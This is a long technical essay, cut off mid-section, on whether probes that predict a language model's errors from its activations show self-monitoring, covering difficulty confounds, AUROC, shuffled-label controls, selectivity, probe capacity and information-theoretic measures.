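# What a self-monitoring probe's remaining accuracy shows after confounds are controlled

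## Self-monitoring probes and the argument from a remaining signal

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity holds. The method spread between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly used it to look for information about language, such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. Many newer probes look for information about the model itself. Some predict, before a language model has written anything, whether its answer will be wrong. These probes often do better than chance, and often still do after researchers control for rival explanations, such as some questions being harder than others. Some researchers conclude from such results that the model keeps track of its own performance, while others think this conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

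### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, called an activation, that usually contains thousands of numbers. These numbers are unlabeled, and inspecting them one by one reveals little.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many inputs, save each input's activation *h* at a chosen layer and position, and pair it with a label *y*, such as whether a film review is favourable. They then train a classifier to predict *y* from *h*, without changing the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, gives the usual linear form as *ŷ = g(Wh + b)*, where *W* and *b* are the weights the probe learns and *g* is a fixed function that turns the result into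 a prediction. With a yes-or-no label, such a probe amounts to a direction in activation space, and activations further along that direction get higher scores.

A self-monitoring probe is one whose label describes the model's own processing or success. For example, in *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put trivia questions from a public dataset, TriviaQA, to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the activation at each question's last token, before the model began to answer, and then marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe takes almost no fitting, because its direction is just the difference between the average activation before right answers and the average before wrong ones.

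A probe can memorise its training examples, so it should be judged only on cases left out of training. Cencerrado and colleagues divided their questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this so that each part served once as the test. They set aside another 10,000 questions for choosing which layer to read. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper on the same small model, Ouro, had inflated results because each source item produced several data rows, and a random split put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets.

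The simplest score for a probe is accuracy, the share of cases it labels correctly, but this is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. Kirin found that Ouro, given enough room to finish, got 94.2 percent of its readable answers right on a set of grade-school maths problems. A rule that always predicts "right" would be 94.2 percent accurate on those answers without using any input.

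For this reason most of these studies report AUROC (some write AUC), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three questions that the model will answer correctly get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that it will get wrong get 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each of the three with each of the two gives six pairs. The question that the model will get right has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, however common right answers are. On held-out trivia questions, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models, reached 0.804, so it ranks a right-wrong pair correctly about four times in five.

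An AUROC of 0.804 establishes that future success is decodable from the activation. It leaves open what the probe is ranking the questions by.

### What self-monitoring would be

Psychologists have a standard account of self-monitoring, which comes from Nelson and Narens (1990). *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, adopts it. In this account, an object level does the task, while a meta level receives information about how accurately the task is going (monitoring) and adjusts what the object level does (control). Monitoring can occur without control, as when a system registers that its answer may be wrong but gives it anyway. Research on language models uses these terms more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "metacognition" in this research covers anything from calibrated confidence scores to a model's written remarks on its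 own output. It therefore asks of each finding what the model monitors, what the evidence is, and whether the result of that monitoring is used to control anything.

A probe that predicts a model's errors gives researchers an error monitor, but it is not a meta level, because the researchers attach it from outside. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds that the patient may never hear.

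The content of the signal matters as much as its place in the system. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) distinguishes first-order representations, which are about the world (an object, a goal, a remembered event), from higher-order representations, which are about first-order ones. A higher-order representation might encode how strong or noisy a first-order signal is, or whether it came from the senses or from imagination. For a model facing a trivia question, "this question is about Hindu scripture" and "this question is obscure" are first-order, while "the answer I have retrieved is unreliable" would be higher-order. All three could help a probe predict errors.

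Correlation cannot show whether a probe has found self-monitoring or only a first-order representation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that language models do everything through their activations, including sentiment analysis, yet nobody thinks that reading sentiment from those activations shows that a model is introspecting on its sentiment representations. In their view, a state is not *about* a first-order representation just because the two vary together.

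A probe's name does not show what it measures either. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for what they call functional metacognitive states, including "self-assessed capability". They took the labels for that probe from the wording of the prompts, half of which told the model that it was an expert mathematician and half that it was a small model prone to mistakes. In Qwen3-30B, the probe separated the two with 90 percent accuracy at the output of the first layer, as one would expect if it were picking up the words of the prompt. Li and colleagues also changed models' behaviour by pushing activations along some of their probe directions. This is evidence that those directions affect the output, but it does not show that the probe measures the model's assessment of itself.

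### Why difficulty is the main rival

The trivia probe has a better label, since whether Llama answers correctly is a fact about Llama. But the label also has causes outside Llama. Hard questions produce errors, and the difficulty is often visible in the question, for example in an obscure name, a request for an exact year, or a long chain of conditions. Kirin compares a probe that uses these cues to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who is often right without watching the student.

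Input difficulty here means how hard a question is for models in general. It confounds any probe of correctness because it is a property of the input that also predicts errors. There is good evidence that models find many of the same questions hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two models that were each right on a random 70 percent of questions would agree 58 percent of the time. But a probe could still predict much of a model's correctness from the difficulty that models share, without using any information private to that model.

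Problem difficulty is also easy to find in activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, using problems from a school mathematics contest. One probe predicted how hard human students had found each problem, and the other predicted how often the model itself succeeded. The rank correlation between prediction and truth was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success. A predictor using only weighted word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues nonetheless write that language models "internally encode estimates of their own success", partly because their probes predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty scores did.

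Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a predictor trained only on the text of the questions, as encoded by a separate embedding model, with no access to the activations of the model under study. On held-out trivia questions, the text predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.852 against the probe's 0.804. The probe did better only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where it scored 0.826 against 0.759. The probe mostly transferred better to new kinds of question. When both were trained on trivia and tested on which country a city belongs to, Llama 3.1 8B's probe scored 0.732 and the text predictor 0.663. Cencerrado and colleagues take this transfer as evidence of a genuine signal of self-competence. It is some evidence, but a general sense of which names are obscure would also transfer from trivia to cities.

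*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes two confounds related to difficulty. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict its errors by recognising history questions. If a dataset mixes two-option questions with open ones, the probe can exploit the fact that guesses are more often right on two-option questions. In the history case, the weakness does belong to the model, but the activation need only encode the topic. The probe learns the link between topic and failure from its training labels, so it can end up with a fact about the model that the activation never contained.

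*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds a third, which arises when benchmarks mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. On these benchmarks, a probe for correctness does little more than detect recent dates. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data, so that an early date no longer implies a right answer. To control for cues in the question's text more generally, it also trains a rival classifier on features of the prompt alone, such as length, year and keywords, and credits the activations only with what their probe achieves beyond that classifier. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this second control.

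### The argument in five premises

A probe's remaining signal is how far it stays above chance after such controls. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) is a typical case. Its probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 programming tasks, and reached an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco then fitted each of the activation's 2,560 numbers to prompt length, subtracted the fitted part, and trained the probe on the rest, which still gave 0.842. Di Cicco describes what survives this kind of subtraction as "genuinely the representation's own".

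Getting from a figure like 0.842 to a model that monitors itself takes five premises.

1. *The accuracy is truly above chance.* If this is false, there is nothing to explain, and the score reflects luck, a wrong baseline or a flaw in how the researchers split the data.
2. *The probe reads the signal and does not compute it.* If this is false, the activations hold only raw material, and the probe itself works out which answers will fail.
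3. *The controls removed the confounds.* Otherwise the remaining signal may simply be difficulty, topic or length, in a form that the controls missed.
4. *What remains concerns this model's own state.* If it does not, an outside reader of the same question could recover the same information, and the probe has measured the question.
5. *The model uses the signal, and uses it as information about itself.* If this fails, either nothing the model goes on to do depends on the signal, or something does but treats it as a fact about the input.

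Therefore the model monitors itself.

The fifth premise requires that the model use the signal and that it represent the signal as a state of its own. "Use" means a causal contribution to what the model does next, including its later internal computation, so a model that registered its own unreliability and answered anyway would still meet the first requirement. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can also hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and a probe detects those just as readily. Causal contribution alone does not satisfy the second requirement. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The activation would cause the report, and the report would be reliable, but nothing in the system would represent the activation as one of the system's own states.

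Tests with arbitrary labels bear on the first two premises, and simpler probes also bear on the second. Better measures of difficulty and more thorough removal of its influence bear on the third. Activations from other models are relevant to the fourth, and interventions on the running model to the fifth. A higher AUROC mainly supports the first premise. Di Cicco's result supports that premise well, with 50 random splits and a narrow margin of error, and the linear probe gives the second some support. The third is weak because Di Cicco controlled only for length, even though the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, so most of what makes a programming task hard was still available to the probe. The study did not test the fourth or fifth.

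Kirin's design does better on the third premise because it holds the question fixed. Ouro answered the same question several times, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74 percent of the time. The question's difficulty cannot explain that, since it was the same for both attempts. The problem is then the fourth premise, because a separate language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well, so much of the information was in the text itself. Kirin makes no claim about the fifth premise, and writes that nothing in the study shows the model using the signal.

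One premise can also fail while another holds. Lugoloobi and colleagues observed that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that human students had found harder, even where the model solved them reliably. This correlation cannot establish that a representation of difficulty drives the behaviour. If one does, the model uses a signal that a probe can read, but the signal is about the problem rather than the model. A failed premise also does not prove that self-monitoring is absent. Singh and colleagues reject the current evidence for introspection, but say they have not shown that models lack it.

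## Chance level, control tasks and selectivity

The argument's first premise is that the probe's accuracy is truly above chance, which depends on what counts as chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Like AUROC, it has a chance level of 0.5 however unequal the classes are. But an uninformative probe scores 0.5 only on average across many test sets, and it will score somewhat higher or lower on any one of them.

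### Luck and the choice of layer

Suppose a probe classifies 54 percent of 200 test items correctly, and half the items are positive. The standard error for random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so 54 percent is only about one standard error above chance. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in seven.

The risk grows if researchers try every layer and report the best. Among 32 useless probes with independent errors, the best would on average score about two standard errors above chance, at 57 percent. The errors of real probes are far from independent, because each layer builds on the output of the one before and all the probes are tested on the same items, so the true bias is smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this bias in probes for information about the characters in a word. With 12 layers per model,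 the best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of a layer chosen on separate data, depending on the task. A bias of that size hardly matters for a probe far above chance, but it could account for most of a remaining signal of 0.02.

Di Cicco avoided the bias with nested cross-validation. In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco set aside a fifth of the programming tasks, chose the layer by cross-validation within the other four fifths, and then tested the probe once on the set-aside tasks. This gave an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008. The margin is too narrow for a claim about new tasks because all 50 test sets come from the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC, applied to the 178 tasks that the model passed and the 266 that it failed, gives about ±0.035. Even with this wider margin, the AUROC is well above the chance level of 0.5.

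### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also measure the chance level directly by shuffling the labels among the cases, training the same probe on the shuffled labels, testing it, and repeating this many times. The scores form a permutation null, the range of results to expect if activations and labels were unrelated. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model beat all 200 shuffled runs at every probed layer from the 16th onward, which gives a p-value of about 1/201, or 0.005. If researchers pick the best layer for the real labels, they must also pick the best layer for each shuffled run, or the null will be too low.

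A single run on shuffled labels can reveal a problem, but it cannot replace the full distribution of shuffled scores. Kirin also trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, where random picks succeed 28 percent of the time. Four of these probes, each trained once on shuffled labels, scored 33 to 42 percent, and Kirin could not find out why. Ouro runs its layers four times per token. On the first pass, the probe trained on real labels at layer 8 scored 12 points above the calculated chance level but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

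Beating even a full permutation null shows only that some link exists between activations and labels, because shuffling breaks every such link, including those that come from difficulty or length. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which probes Qwen3-8B for errors in financial question answering, got the expected AUROC of about 0.5 with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe reached 0.625 on a copy of the model with random weights. Since that copy was untrained, the probe must have relied on surface features of the text still present in its activations. The paper therefore uses about 0.63 instead of 0.5 as the baseline for its gains.

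### Splits by question, and repeated stimuli

A chance level of 0.5 also assumes that the test cases are new to the probe. A random split can break this assumption when several cases share a source. The ScientistQA dataset, for example, contains several questions about each person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a multilayer probe for wrong answers by a Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.765 when the test questions concerned people absent from training. The same design reached 0.904 when the questions were split at random. A second detection method in the same comparison gained only 0.009 from the random split, so the size of this gain depends on the classifier as well as the data.

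A grouped split fixes this by keeping all cases from one source on the same side. The identifiers used for grouping need careful checking. Kirin's answer-ranking probe scored 0.669 on a split where 195 maths items with clashing identifiers ended up on both sides, and 0.627 on a split without them. Grouping sometimes has almost no effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect corrupted reasoning, keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of five models.

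Leakage can push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset made up of pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. Under a random split, the probe was often trained on one member of a pair and tested on the other, to which it assigned the first one's label. Its accuracy at layer 8 was 24 percent, compared with 56 percent when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

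The most thorough measurement of this kind of leakage comes from neuroscience, where researchers train decoders on brain recordings much as others train probes on activations. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, re-examined a public dataset of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from ten people, who each viewed 72 images 72 times. The images came from six categories, such as human faces and fruit or vegetables. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 trained and tested their decoders on responses to the same images.

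Kilgallen and colleagues trained each decoder once, then tested it separately on further responses to the training images and on responses to new images. For the eight decoders they took from the affected papers, accuracy was 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points higher on the training images. The decoder with the most inflated accuracy scored 51.3 percent on those images and 43.3 percent on new ones, where chance is 16.7 percent. Inflation was also greater in decoders with higher apparent accuracy, by about 0.26 points for each extra point.

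They then regrouped the images into 12 meaningless categories, each with one image from each of the six real categories. Nothing distinguishes these pseudo-categories, so no decoder should beat chance, which is about 8.3 percent. The decoders scored up to 19.5 percent on familiar images, but all scored at chance on new ones.

The decoders had learned to recognise individual images and associate each with its category. The pseudo-categories revealed this because each image kept the same arbitrary label whenever it recurred. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings would have missed it, because that breaks the link between an image and its category.

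### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had turned the same idea into a general test for probes. It bears on the second premise of the argument, that the probe reads the signal and does not compute it. Probes could predict a word's part of speech very accurately from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Hewitt and Liang asked whether this showed that the activations encode parts of speech or only that the probe had learned the task. Their test, which they called a control task, has four steps:

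1. For each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract the result from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

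A control task assigns each word a random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. ELMo could not have learned these pairings in training, so the probe itself has to learn them. Apart from lucky guesses, it can then tag words in held-out sentences correctly only if they also occurred in its training sentences. A high control score therefore shows that the probe can memorise a long list of words and tags, and so could have done the same on the real task.

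| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Its low selectivity makes its accuracy poor evidence about whether ELMo's activations contain information about parts of speech, but does not show that they lack it. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe also memorised enough to reach 71.2 percent on the control task.

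Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) objected in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. They ran the part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8 percent on the trained model and 35.8 percent on the random one, and a multilayer probe's was 69.6 and 45.7 percent. If the control measured only a probe's ability to memorise, the same probe should have done equally well on both models. The probe does learn the word-tag pairs itself, but it must also identify each word from its activations, and some activations make that easier than others.

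Low selectivity can mean that the probe is powerful, or that the activations make words easy to identify. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that probes can access word identity more easily in the first layer. Selectivity remains a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but between layers or models, differences in selectivity depend on how well the activations encode both the target and the word.

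### Prompts that appear only once

Barez and colleagues still put control-task baselines first among their standards for probing research. They describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", but leave out the requirement that the labelled items recur. Datasets for self-monitoring probes usually don't meet this requirement. A trivia question, for example, usually appears only once in a dataset, whereas a common word appears in thousands of sentences.

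Suppose researchers give each question a random label, "right" or "wrong", and split the data by question. No test question occurs in training, so the probe's control accuracy will be at chance even if it has memorised every training example. Selectivity then equals accuracy on the real task minus chance, so it gives no information beyond that accuracy.

In published controls of this kind, accuracy is close to chance, as expected. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a multilayer probe on the activations for two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. For the control task, they permuted the answers at random. Control accuracy was 0.49 to 0.52 for all six models, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are the real-task accuracies minus about 0.5. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way probe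 for 13 models, and every average accuracy was between 0.326 and 0.341, where chance is 0.333.

Such a result does not show how much the probe could learn by itself. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D, and treats above-chance accuracy on these answers as a sign of the probe's capacity. But even a probe of unlimited capacity would stay at 25 percent on questions it had never seen, so a control score at chance does not show that the probe is weak.

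Control conditions meant to be uninformative can help find faults in the data. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of honesty, also trained a separate control probe called a fingerprint probe. One control condition, meant to be uninformative, used two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty, but the fingerprint probe's AUROC was close to 1.0. Near-identical activations on both sides of the split caused this result, and grouping them removed the leak.

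### Control labels that follow a nuisance variable

A control task becomes informative again if its labels follow something that recurs across prompts, such as topic, length or position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then copied each activation into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone, and tested it on questions that weren't in its training data.

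The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. Earlier work had found that activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed by working out the position and predicting that position's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this:

- The *origin control* gives all activations at a position the same random label. As with Hewitt and Liang's words, a probe can solve it only by working out the position and memorising the label that goes with it.
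- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions recover there becomes random. A probe can beat chance only by predicting the success rates.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
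| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recover position to some extent, since they scored well above 0.5 on labels that depended only on position. The within-position control, which is more relevant to the real result, shows that a probe using only the success rate of each position would score only about 0.55 on Llama. The remaining 0.284 must come from differences between activations at the same position. This selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, one per task and model, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task.

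*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on small models trained on formal tasks such as bracket matching. It shuffled whole label sequences between inputs, which also preserves how common each label is at each position. On the bracket task, control accuracy stayed at about 0.242, the level achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000.

Neither of Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls holds question difficulty fixed. If a question is easy, activations from many points in its reasoning may recover the answer, and a probe that detects easy questions will score well. The within-position shuffle removes this pattern along with every other difference between questions, so the 0.284 may include the effect of difficulty. Mehrafarin and Konstas found no significant correlation between a probe's AUROC on a task and the model's accuracy on that task, but this comparison between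 tasks doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty within a task.

The same method could be applied to difficulty. Shuffling the pass and fail labels within each difficulty tier of Di Cicco's programming tasks would preserve each tier's success rate, and a probe trained on the shuffled labels would show how accurate a probe can be by recognising the tier alone. This would not control for variation in difficulty within a tier.

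### What high selectivity leaves open

High selectivity against a word-type or position control rules out only the explanation that the probe succeeded by recognising the word or position and applying what it had memorised about it. High selectivity against random labels for unique prompts rules out only that the fitting procedure produces good scores even when the labels are unrelated to the prompts. Barez and colleagues go further and take high selectivity to indicate that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". They also warn that a probe may instead detect something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Selectivity does not protect against this unless the control labels follow the correlated variable.

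This gap is serious because classifiers that cannot detect self-monitoring would still have positive selectivity. With random labels for each prompt, control performance would be an AUROC of about 0.5. Di Cicco's classifier that used only prompt length would then have a selectivity of 0.157, and the probe on the untrained network in *Confidently Wrong* would have a selectivity of 0.125. In the trivia experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor that read only the question's text would have a selectivity of 0.352, higher than the 0.304 for the probe on the model's own activations.

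A grouped split does not remove difficulty either, since a probe can recognise that an unseen question is hard. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) split its data by question and scored detectors of false answers in two ways, first by ranking answers to all questions together and then by ranking only answers to the same question. On the benchmark TruthfulQA, a detector called HARP did noticeably worse when scored the second way, which suggests that part of its success came from telling questions apart. A probe that reads only the prompt, such as Di Cicco's, cannot be evaluated the second way because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

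Selectivity also doesn't fully establish the second premise. It penalises a probe for memorising random labels, but those labels contain no rule that applies to new prompts. A probe might combine several features of a question, such as an obscure name and a request for an exact year, into a prediction of failure that the model never computes. That rule would work on new questions, and no control task with random labels would reveal that it came from the probe.

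## Probe capacity: reading a signal or computing it

A probe's capacity is how complex a function it can learn. A probe with too little capacity can miss information that the model stores and uses, while one with too much can compute the label from pieces of information that the model never combined.

### A comparison that only the probe makes

Suppose a model answers questions about short passages, and each question and each passage is in English or French. The model fails whenever the two languages differ. One number in its activation, *a*, is 1 if the question is in French and 0 otherwise, and another number, *b*, encodes the passage's language in the same way. The label "will fail" is then the exclusive or (XOR) of *a* and *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose also that nothing in the model compares the two languages.

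A linear probe scores each case as *w₁a + w₂b*, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking:

| Question in French (*a*) | Passage in French (*b*) | Model fails (*a* XOR *b*) | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w₁* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w₂* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w₁ + w₂* |

If the four cases are equally common, failures and successes have the same average score, *(w₁ + w₂)/2*. Comparing each failure with each success gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever the weights. A multilayer probe with only two hidden units can compute *max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)*, which equals the label in all four cases, so its AUROC is 1. The activation contains everything needed to predict the failure, but only the probe makes the comparison that produces the prediction.

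Linear probes can also combine features, as long as adding them is enough. Suppose the model failed whenever either text was in French, and *a* and *b* were each 1 if the corresponding text was in French and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could then predict every failure from *a + b*, although the model itself never computed that sum.

The XOR of two bits can become linearly readable by accident. For bits *a* and *b*, it equals *a + b − 2ab*, and a model may compute the product *ab*, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, for some unrelated purpose. Marks considered a similar explanation in a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, after observing that language models often have linear directions for such XORs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found the effect in a toy network for computing whether pairs of inputs are both 1. Reading out the XOR took weights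 of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for a single input bit. A probe whose training penalises large weights will therefore tend to find the single bit first.

A probe can also make the opposite error and miss information that the network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a multilayer output layer in place of the usual linear one. The network got about 95 percent of held-out problems right. In runs where its embeddings had no circular structure, a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. Anyone relying on that probe would have concluded that the activations held little information about the answer, even though the network's output layer could produce the right answer from them on nearly all problems.

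### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation *A* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

*I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)*

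Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and *H(Y | A)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers cannot calculate *H(Y | A)* directly, but they can estimate an upper limit on it from a probe's average log loss on held-out cases, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Subtracting that loss from *H(Y)* gives a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view a weak probe only underestimates the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding it.

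They then derive a result that makes their own measure look less useful. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about anything else. A model's activations are computed from its input *Q*, so

*I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; Q)*

If every input produces different activations, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, one could in principle recover the input from the activations, so both contain the same amount of information about the property being probed. They proved this for BERT, a language model from 2018, and parts of speech. When a self-monitoring probe reads the activation before the model answers, that activation likewise cannot contain more information about the coming error than the question does, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out from the question whatever the model works out. Any advantage of activations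 over the question must lie in how easily a reader with limited computing power can get at the information.

Hewitt and Liang had instead argued that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them, so its success is weak evidence about the model.

Real probes also fall short of the ideal probe that the argument requires. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context, on part-of-speech labels in 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, although BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes to finite data, and they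 recommend that researchers find a rigorous way to measure ease of extraction.

### Measuring ease of extraction

One such measure specifies who is doing the reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. They define *Hᵥ(Y | A)* as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in *V* can reach when given *A*, and *Hᵥ(Y)* as the lowest it can reach without *A*. The V-information is the difference:

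*Iᵥ(A → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | A)*

If *V* contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a limited *V*, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text does, but almost no V-information for an ordinary reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without adding any.

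In the two-language example, the activation carries 0 bits of V-information about failure for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with two hidden units. Both figures are correct, but neither shows which set of probes resembles the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues also prove that the possible error in estimating V-information grows with the complexity of *V* and, for typical choices of *V*, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. More flexible probes therefore need more data before their scores are reliable.

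Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort instead. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress them, but Bob needs the probe as well, so the total length is

*L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)*

where *p(yᵢ | hᵢ)* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label for activation *hᵢ*. Alice can pay for the probe in two ways. With a variational code, she describes its weights, giving less precision to weights that matter less. With an online code, she never sends the probe:

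1. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without compression.
2. She and Bob each train the same probe on that batch.
3. Alice uses this probe to compress the next, larger batch.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The online code is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. On ELMo's word embeddings, the layer before any context enters, a large multilayer probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent). The code lengths were greater for the random tags, as expected, with the online code taking 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was never shorter for the random tags.

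The small size of many datasets is a problem for self-monitoring probes. Di Cicco's dataset had 444 programming tasks, so Alice could send all the pass or fail labels uncompressed in 444 bits. A linear probe on those activations has 2,560 weights, and describing them with even one bit each would take 2,560 bits. A short code also doesn't rule out a probe that does the decisive computation, since the XOR probe above needs only two hidden units. And a direction that is hard for a probe to learn may still be easy for the model to read, because the model learned its weights from far more text than any probing dataset contains.

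With either measure, researchers still have to choose a kind of probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging accuracy and complexity together, which at least shows how much capacity each gain in accuracy required.

### What activations add to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reject the premise that probing should estimate mutual information, and use V-information to ask a narrower question. The usual comparison with a baseline *B* trains one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracts:

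*Perf(A) − Perf(B)*

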